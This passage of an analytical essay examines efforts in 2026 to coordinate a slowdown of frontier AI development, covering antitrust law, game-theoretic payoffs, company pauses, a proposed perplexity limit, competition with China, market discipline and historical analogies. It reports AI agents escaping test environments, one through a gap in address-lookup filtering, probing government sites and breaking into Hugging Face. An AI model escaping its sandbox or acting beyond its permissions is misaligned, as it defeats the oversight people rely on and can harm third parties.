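- If each company signs separately with the same auditor, one company's failure still stops the others' work. But the companies could argue that a court should weigh the benefits.
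- If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

Any arrangement of the second kind would have some chance in court. Judges sometimes decline to apply the automatic rule to a type of agreement they have little experience with, and a safety pause would be new to them. But even if the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission chose not to sue under a friendly administration, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still bring cases.

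Legal risk lowers the expected payoff for slowing down together. If it cuts that payoff from 4 to 3.5 in the assurance game, a company needs to be 80 percent confident, rather than 67 percent, that its rival will slow down too. If the payoff falls to 3, the company has no reason to slow down. Cautious lawyers may also stop executives from making the specific, conditional promises that would have given their rivals confidence. Slowing down alone carries the least legal risk, but it pays 0 if a rival keeps racing.

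Years ago, OpenAI made an unusual promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead thinks that stopping could count as a unilateral decision, but that assisting a rival would need the rival's consent and might therefore be an illegal agreement. A more basic problem is that the charter does not define which projects qualify or how close they must be.

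### From February to September 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics were still criticizing the company for this in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A company that pauses unilaterally gets a payoff of 0 if its rivals keep racing, so a company that doubted its rivals would pause would drop such a commitment in either game. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would join a mutual slowdown. But it gives other companies a reason to doubt any later promise that Anthropic could withdraw as easily.

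The next large move came from employees of leading AI companies, 1,171 of whom had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by the end of July. IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

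The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. They did not ask their employers to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. That reason fits the assurance game, because if many companies privately want to slow down but don't know that the others do too, a public list of names could raise everyone's confidence. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

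*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals at a company meeting. The next day, Saturday 12 September, leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace development and warning that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis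 of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps of Amodei's plan. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to bring in authoritarian ones.

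The outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, are the part that most resembles inspection in the games. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that such access remains voluntary and under the company's control until the measures are settled and public. An evaluator whom rivals distrust would also do little to raise their confidence, however good the inspection is. Anthropic had suggested METR, which investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, but *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) found that sceptics saw too many financial and personal ties between the two organisations.

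It was also unclear how much slower the companies meant to go. Altman said pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A company could fit that description while releasing models faster than it did the year before.

### David Sacks's dare

Late that Saturday the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down at once, before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their statements would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape regulation for their own benefit. Sacks had already opposed an AI regulator in August. Fortune (2026) reported that he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and argued that it would create queues and handicap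 the United States against China.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown that the leading companies negotiate among themselves could preserve their lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits, and he opposed Amodei's idea of an antitrust waiver to let them do it. Olson noted that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion while describing its product as a possible danger to humanity.

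A company that took the dare and slowed down alone, at a real disadvantage to itself, would give good evidence that it meant what it said. But refusing would not prove a company insincere, because it might be sincere and less than two-thirds sure that its rivals would slow down too. Altman gave part of an answer when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, but the rest has to come from what the companies did.

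### What the companies did

OpenAI had started to slow some of its work a month before Amodei's essay. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. The company said it would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

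In this case, a company kept a written commitment. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. The policy leaves OpenAI to judge its own compliance. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject the recommendation.

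On 18 August, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also stopped some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. The interruption to Astra was short, as OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, at most five weeks after announcing the slowdown. Demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

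A more serious pause followed Amodei's essay. On 20 September an agent in training escaped its isolated test environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), reports that OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its newest models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The company decided never to restart the training run in which the escape happened, and planned a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers carried on as usual. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was the company's second pause in three months.

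On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*). The model was more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported at the time that the company had planned to release it in October. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI skipped a release, but customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model.

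There is less evidence about Anthropic. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. The newspaper doesn't say how long the pause was or how much training was non-essential. None of these accounts describes a pause at SpaceX or Google DeepMind.

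At least one company did slow down in a way that outsiders could notice. OpenAI later said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But it is doubtful that this was pacing, because OpenAI stopped after an agent escaped and planned to resume once it had better safeguards. A company with no competitors would have the same reason to stop, since another escape could harm its customers and lead to lawsuits. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes slow down when its own systems misbehave. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI will slow down because its rivals have promised to, or that they will follow when it does.

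### A common limit

In late November the discussion moved on to what the companies would limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure and published OpenAI's results on it, going back to GPT-3.5.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Models that predict text better have lower perplexity. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns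 from a huge quantity of text.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, included the measure in a wider proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

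The lack of checks and penalties matters in both games. If nobody checks for cheating, detection depends on luck and leaks. If there is no penalty, the only deterrent is the prospect that rivals will start racing again.

On Felstead's analysis, a company can lawfully decide to slow down, but an agreement between companies to do so could violate antitrust law. Pachocki suggested that companies could individually adopt common limits, which is close to the arrangement that carries little antitrust risk. Constantin says that Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits, which would carry more.

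Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Giving such figures to a competitor has a downside, as Pachocki had acknowledged, so this exchange was slightly stronger evidence of willingness to cooperate than statements alone. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and be easy to game.

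A limit on pretraining loss may fail to slow companies down, mainly because it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and pretraining loss does not measure those gains. A company that had reached the limit could keep to it and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead, so inspectors would record it as slow while it was still racing.

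Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how large this gap might be. It tracks reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the result carried over to the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Gains that would have taken 12 months would take about 23 (16 to 34 across the interval).

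Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over, particularly if a cap left companies with no way to improve their models except reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. Companies would probably then spend much more on both, so the estimate is an upper limit on the slowdown. Even so, doubling the time available would be a large gain if it held. The two companies have at least begun to argue about a specific number, after agreeing only on a word in September.

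### The lead over China

In the 12 September essay, Amodei argued that companies that might not join an agreement limit how much the others can slow down. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, and that if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

If American companies slow to a fraction *s* of their old speed while Chinese developers keep improving at that old speed, an American lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months. A six-month lead would let the American companies stop completely for six months or continue at half speed for a year. OpenBrain's two-month lead in *AI 2027* would allow half speed for only four months. The lead could last longer than this, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from. But the usable slowdown may be shorter, because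 nobody knows the lead exactly and a cautious government would plan around a low estimate.

A rival outside the agreement changes the games even for companies that trust each other completely. Suppose that if the rival overtakes the two American companies while both slow down, each company's payoff falls from 4 to 1. In the assurance game, a one-in-six chance of this lowers the value of slowing together to 3.5, and each company must then be 80 percent confident that the other will slow down, up from 67 percent. At a one-in-three chance, the value falls to 3, the same as racing while the other company slows down, so no amount of trust between the two makes slowing down the better choice.

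Amodei's company, Anthropic, thinks there is some room to slow down. It has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient for the best models, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Slowing down therefore depends on policy about computing power, since anything that helps Chinese companies obtain more of it also shortens the time for which American companies can slow down without falling behind.

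China showed little sign of joining in. Berkowitz wrote on 13 September that nobody there was having a similar moment of alarm, and Olson reported that China was not expected to cooperate with a voluntary slowdown. Chinese start-ups have also made most of the best open models, which some American businesses use to save money. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the US government might want to restrict the Chinese models, and the businesses that use them would object. Both accounts of what China would do come from American journalists, however, and expecting the other side to refuse can be one reason nobody makes a serious offer.

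Amodei proposes a series of agreements with authoritarian governments, which Huamani and Chan set out from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body. An even harder one would limit how fast AI systems can develop improved versions of themselves. The hardest would be a full slowdown or pause.

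Amodei argues that a speed limit on AI development, slowing it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", would give up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other. If China accepted the same limit, the United States could slow down without using up its lead. But a limit on research inside data centres is harder to verify than a cap on missiles. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines now, so that the option exists if both governments later want it.

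Without such an agreement, every delay uses up part of the same lead. Suppose the leading American companies are six months ahead, lose one month repairing their test environments, and lose two more when a regulator orders them to stop training. They then have only three months left for any slowdown they have promised each other.

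## Whether markets will punish unsafe AI

*Market discipline* is the pressure on a company to be safe that comes from customers, investors, insurers and the cost of lawsuits. It can apply even to a company that ignores its government and its rivals. It is attractive to rely on because it doesn't require a treaty or a president's continued interest.

Market pressure can prevent a catastrophe only if it comes beforehand. People have to notice a lesser sign of danger, connect it to a particular company's conduct, and penalize that company enough to change its plans.

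| Who applies the pressure | What they must see beforehand | What they must connect it to | What must cost the company money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Failures or test results that differ between products | The product they use, rather than AI in general | Cancelled subscriptions and lost contracts |
| Investors | Incidents, near misses and the odds of something worse | One company's future profits | A lower share price while the company still needs to raise money |
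| Insurers | Enough past claims, or good enough tests, to estimate losses | The safety practices of the company they insure | Higher premiums for riskier companies |
| Courts | Evidence that a victim can obtain | A developer's negligence or a defect in its model | Damages for small harms that are large enough to deter big ones |

None of these groups sees much of a model that a company uses only internally. Even when a product is sold publicly, a clear warning can have little lasting effect. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing's shares fell by about 7 percent that day, but on 1 March 2019 they closed at a record high. Investors knew about the deaths, but people still disagreed about how much to blame Boeing's flight-control software and how much the airline. Nine days after the record high, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people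 and bringing the total to 346. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the market punished Boeing heavily as its shares began a long decline.

### Limited liability

Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they have invested. Suppose an AI company has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, its owners can lose at most that amount, so their expected loss is $1 billion, or 1 percent of the expected cost they impose.

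A safety measure that halves the risk saves the world an expected $50 billion but saves the shareholders only $500 million. If the measure costs $2 billion, its benefit to the world is 25 times its cost, but a company that cares only about its shareholders will refuse it.

Larger companies have more to lose. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion after its shares began trading in November 2026, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). For a company of that size, the same 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster carries an expected liability of $20 billion, a fifth of the expected harm. Many shareholders also own pieces of the rest of the economy. A pension fund would lose on its other holdings in such a disaster, which gives it a reason to want more caution than a founder whose whole fortune is in one company. But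 each fund owns a small stake and would have to pay for a campaign that mostly benefits others. And if a catastrophe leaves nobody able to sue, the company pays no damages, however much it is worth.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for a smaller incident if it could easily have been a catastrophe too large to compensate. Suppose such an incident has a 10 percent chance of happening and the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance. If the court took everything the $100 billion company had after the smaller incident, the company's expected liability would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. That is a much stronger incentive, but a judge would have to bankrupt a company over a disaster that didn't happen, and the expected liability would still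 be only a tenth of the expected harm.

### Customers

The strongest case of people leaving an AI product on ethical grounds came out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. At the end of February 2026, as relations between the two broke down, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. TechCrunch, using estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT mobile app rose 295 percent in one day, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude jumped. Within days OpenAI amended the agreement to spell out limits on domestic surveillance, and Sam Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

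Conditions for a boycott were unusually good because the deal was public, a single company had made it, and users could easily switch to a rival product. Even so, the percentage measures the increase over an ordinary day, when few people delete the app. It doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users left, how many of them had been paying, or how many came back. Employees and civil-liberties advocates were also complaining, so customers may have been only partly responsible for the amendment. And the users were objecting to what a government might do with the model, not to a danger they had discovered in the model itself.

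The break-in at Hugging Face that July was a better test of whether customers punish a safety failure, but the people harmed were not OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that this was a public request, not a lawsuit, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither part by 27 July. ChatGPT worked as well after the break-in as before, so a subscriber who cancelled would have been acting for somebody else's benefit.

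The September rush for Astra, when OpenAI had to turn new subscribers away, suggests there was no boycott, but it doesn't show that the break-in did not hurt OpenAI's business. Astra was better than its predecessors, and demand might have been higher still without the incident. Total sales don't separate the loss of customers who left in alarm from the gain of those who came for the new model, and businesses on annual contracts may not have been able to leave yet. OpenAI also had no public share price to watch. One can infer only that any loss of customers was too small to stop the company selling all it could supply.

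### Insurers and courts

Insurers can make companies safer out of financial self-interest. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors to examine the boilers they covered, because they had to pay when one exploded. An AI insurer could similarly inspect models and charge careful developers less.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies they sell to businesses. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. When an insurer excludes a risk, it no longer prices that risk, so a careful company no longer earns a discount. Exclusions may still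 help indirectly, because businesses that bear the risk themselves have more reason to demand a safer product.

Insurers worry most about many claims at once. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year on average. If the clients' losses are independent, claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the clients use the same AI model, and a single fault in that model would cause every loss, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion, which could bankrupt it.

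Small, separate harms are the easiest to insure. Tran notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that major insurers are piloting cover for losses from chatbot errors, where it is fairly easy to identify the victim and count the damage. After a disaster such as a nuclear accident, the state often has to pay for losses above the private insurers' limit. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

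Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* goes further and argues that insurers cannot price AI risk at all until governments make clear who is liable. That is a little too strong, since insurers already sell some cover and the paper acknowledges that ordinary negligence law applies to AI developers now. But a policy that pays out at most a few million dollars only requires the insurer to estimate small losses, so its price is almost no evidence of how likely a $10 trillion loss is.

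Their remedy is for governments to license independent organisations that test AI systems. Developers that submit to testing could get cheaper insurance and easier access to government contracts. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, courts would also presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would give developers a financial reason to make their systems safe before any disaster. But the presumption weakens the threat of a lawsuit, which is part of what makes companies careful. If the testers miss a dangerous behaviour, an unsafe developer becomes harder to sue. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model.

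Victims have trouble in court even without such a presumption. They usually have to show that a defect or a careless decision caused their injury, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is also liable. The European Union has revised its product-liability rules to make proof easier, but it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability. In its suit over the July break-in, California at least does not have to prove whose models were responsible.

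### How economists measure investors' reactions

An *event study* estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Economists take the share's actual return over a day or two and subtract the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Economists estimate α and β from the months before the event. β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Suppose β is 1.5 and α is zero. On a day when the market falls 1 percent, the share should fall 1.5 percent. If it falls 4 percent, its abnormal return is −2.5 percent. Any one company may have had other news that day, so they average over many events.

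Data breaches are probably the closest well-studied comparison to an AI incident. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) studied 66 internet security breaches between 1996 and 2001 and found that the companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their value within two days. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) looked at 79 cases in which companies exposed personal information. They found a loss of about 0.6 percent over two days, which then shrank and became statistically insignificant.

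The evidence on product recalls is less settled. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders in drug and car companies lost far more than the recalls cost. Losses that large would give companies a strong incentive to avoid recalls. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence that shareholders had lost money.

A 2 percent fall would take $40 billion off the value of a $2 trillion company. But the 2 percent figure is an average for failures that had already happened and that investors understood reasonably well. An investor who reads that an AI agent has escaped from a test has no comparable record to judge by.

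### 14 September 2026

Monday 14 September was the first trading day after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies called for slower AI development. That day's share prices may not show how investors judge AI risk. The closing falls for chipmakers come from a Korean market report, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026). *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) covers SoftBank and the software companies. The figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are morning prices from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

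| Shares | Change | How slower AI progress could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.9% | Data centres order fewer chips |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | The same |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | OpenAI takes longer to pay off |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | About +2%, +1.6%, +1.4% | They can spend less on data centres |
| Autodesk, Intuit, Adobe | +7.8%, +5.5%, +5.3% | AI competitors take longer to threaten them |

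The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by only 0.48 percent. Chip shares fell about twelve times as far, which is more than they normally would when the market falls by that much, so something affected chipmakers in particular.

Other events may also have pushed share prices down. Brent crude rose to $105.68 a barrel after an attack shut a Saudi pipeline. The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Altman had also put off OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, which gave investors a separate reason to sell SoftBank shares.

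However, oil and interest rates do not explain well why some stocks rose while others fell. Higher rates usually hurt highly valued technology companies of every kind, but Adobe and Alphabet rose. The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted all day, since Xinhua reports that their sector closed 2.8 percent higher.

Fear of dangerous AI doesn't explain the split well either. Alphabet's Google builds some of the most capable models, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. If investors had decided that such models were likely to cause lawsuits or disasters, Alphabet and Microsoft should have fallen with the rest. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg a simpler explanation. If AI stops improving so quickly, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they have. *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (刘, 2026) quotes the portfolio manager David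 Wagner making a similar point, that slower spending on AI might reduce companies' earnings but would leave them with more cash.

Slower growth is the better reading, but a single day can't prove it, and chip shares had been swinging widely all year. They fell 12 percent in two sessions around 1 July as investors moved money from chips into software (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). This was the same pattern as in September, on a larger scale, and it came more than two months before the calls for a slowdown. By the morning after the September fall, AMD had regained 3.5 percent (International Business Times, 2026, *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover*). Luria himself doubted that any slowdown was under way, because no company had announced a halt to training.

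If the growth reading is right, some powerful investors have a financial reason to oppose caution. SoftBank and Nvidia lose money when OpenAI slows down, whether or not the slowdown makes anyone safer. Alphabet and Microsoft may have the opposite incentive, which is slightly hopeful for anyone trying to arrange a slowdown, though the managers of both companies don't have to agree with their shareholders.

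Investors might also fear a catastrophe without share prices showing it, because anyone who bet correctly that AI would kill everyone would not live to spend the winnings. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) suggests looking at interest rates instead. People who expect to die soon, or to become very rich soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Bond yields did rise on 14 September, but oil above $100 and a rate rise expected two days later are enough to explain that without fear of a catastrophe.

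### Investors who had read the warnings

Anthropic's sale of shares that autumn offers a different kind of evidence, because its buyers had received an unusually long list of dangers. The prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in that section, against 15,600 in Meta's. The section warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors still bought more than $93 billion of shares, according to *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026).

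Some buyers may have read the warnings as legal boilerplate, since a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. Others may have understood them in ordinary business terms. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described rogue AI as an operational risk that could lead to legal liability and tighter regulation. Harm to everyone else matters to a shareholder only to the extent that it costs the company money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about risks to the public.

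It is also possible that investors believed every word. Suppose a buyer thinks a share will be worth $100 if nothing terrible happens, and sees a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that makes it worthless. That buyer should still pay up to $90. For the share price to encourage caution, investors would have to notice a safety measure that cut the risk from 10 percent to 9 and then pay $91. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that extra safety testing could instead hurt its competitive position.

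A one-dollar difference in Anthropic's share price would have been undetectable that week. The shares went on sale at $83, reached $115.10 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed the next day at $88.30, down 23 percent from the peak. The semiconductor index fell 10.7 percent on 20 November, nearly twice its fall on 14 September. Troise and Veiga attributed the sell-off to doubts about AI spending, election victories for candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction, and a scandal at Nvidia. In *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, Bomey (2026) added tighter credit to these causes. By 24 November Anthropic was trading below $83, for reasons that Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) called "not immediately clear". Investors can evidently punish AI companies severely, but hardly anyone thought they were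 doing so over safety in November.

### Bondholders in 1914 and 1918

Before the First World War, investors had much more at stake than most AI shareholders do now, and centuries of experience with wars. A government at war borrows heavily and may default, so its bonds should lose value as war becomes more likely. In *Political Risk and the International Bond Market between the 1848 Revolution and the Outbreak of the First World War* (2006), Niall Ferguson found that political crises moved the bonds of the great powers less after about 1880 than before. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 caused little alarm among bondholders. Prices fell sharply only in the second half of July, and the London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and did not reopen until January.

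The investors were not necessarily foolish, since several Balkan crises in the previous six years had ended without a war between the great powers, and anyone who sold in a panic each time had lost money. That pattern would last only as long as the governments involved kept choosing to back down, a condition investors could easily overlook because it had not yet failed. Anyone relying on bond prices for warning of the war would have had about two weeks' notice.

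Holders of Russian bonds had a more explicit warning. In December 1905 the revolutionary council in St Petersburg declared that it would not allow repayment of the tsar's loans if the revolution won. Four months later the Russian government raised one of the largest foreign loans in history, much of it from French savers. The Bolsheviks repudiated the debt in February 1918, after taking power.

Even then the bonds did not become worthless at once. Kim Oosterlinck's *Hope Springs Eternal* (2016) describes how they kept trading in Paris at substantial prices, as holders hoped that the Bolsheviks would lose the civil war, that France would compensate them, or that new states such as Poland would take on part of the debt. The bondholders' legal claims were clear, but the regime that had promised to pay no longer existed, and no court could make its successor pay. In 1997 Russia settled with France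 for $400 million, a small fraction of what the holders' descendants said they were owed.

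## Regimes expected to last: Eastern Europe in 1989 and the Arab world in 2011

French savers lost the money they had put into Russian bonds because Russia's new rulers refused to honour the old rulers' debts. Other institutional assumptions could fail in the same way, since a promise or a law may not outlive the people who enforce it. So it matters how well experts can predict which regimes will last. In 1989 and again in 2011, many experts had a theory, backed by decades of evidence, of why certain governments would survive. Several of those governments fell within months.

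### What American intelligence expected in 1988

The communist governments of Eastern Europe were unpopular, but most specialists thought that the Soviet Union would use force to keep them in power. Soviet troops had put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and had ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. In December 1981, under heavy pressure from Moscow, General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in Poland to crush the independent trade union Solidarity.

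The US intelligence agencies gave their joint view in *Soviet Policy toward Eastern Europe under Gorbachev* (1988), using information available up to 26 May of that year. They thought that several upheavals at once were more likely than at any time in over 30 years, and that trouble was likeliest in Poland, Romania and Hungary. But they also wrote that "The Berlin Wall will stay", called Soviet force "the ultimate controlling factor", and saw "no reason to doubt" that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, would intervene in an extreme case.

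Less than 18 months later, on 9 November 1989, the Berlin Wall opened. Solidarity had already won all but one of the seats it could contest in Poland's election that June, and Hungary had opened its border to fleeing East Germans in September. Czechoslovakia's communists gave up their monopoly on power before the end of November, and Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December. Soviet troops did not intervene in any of these countries.

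The scope condition that no longer held was the Soviet leader's willingness to send troops. Gorbachev signaled this publicly in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system. The speech came too late for the analysts to use, but they already had reasons to doubt that he would invade. They had written that an invasion would do irreparable damage to his image in the West, wreck his foreign policy and threaten his reforms at home. They treated these as constraints on a man who would still invade if he had to, as his predecessors had.

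The precedents were weaker evidence than they looked because they all involved leaders who thought control of Eastern Europe was worth a war. They could not show what a leader with other priorities would do. The Polish case may even have been evidence that the Soviet Union would not intervene. Minutes of a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, made public after the Soviet Union collapsed, record KGB chief Yuri Andropov opposing an invasion even if Solidarity took control of Poland. Jaruzelski declared martial law three days later, so outsiders never saw whether the Soviet Union would have carried out its threat.

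The share of West Germans who expected the division of Germany to end in the foreseeable future rose from 7 percent in 1983 to 23 percent in 1989, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*. The largest group in 1989, 44 percent, were unsure.

### Kuran's hidden preferences

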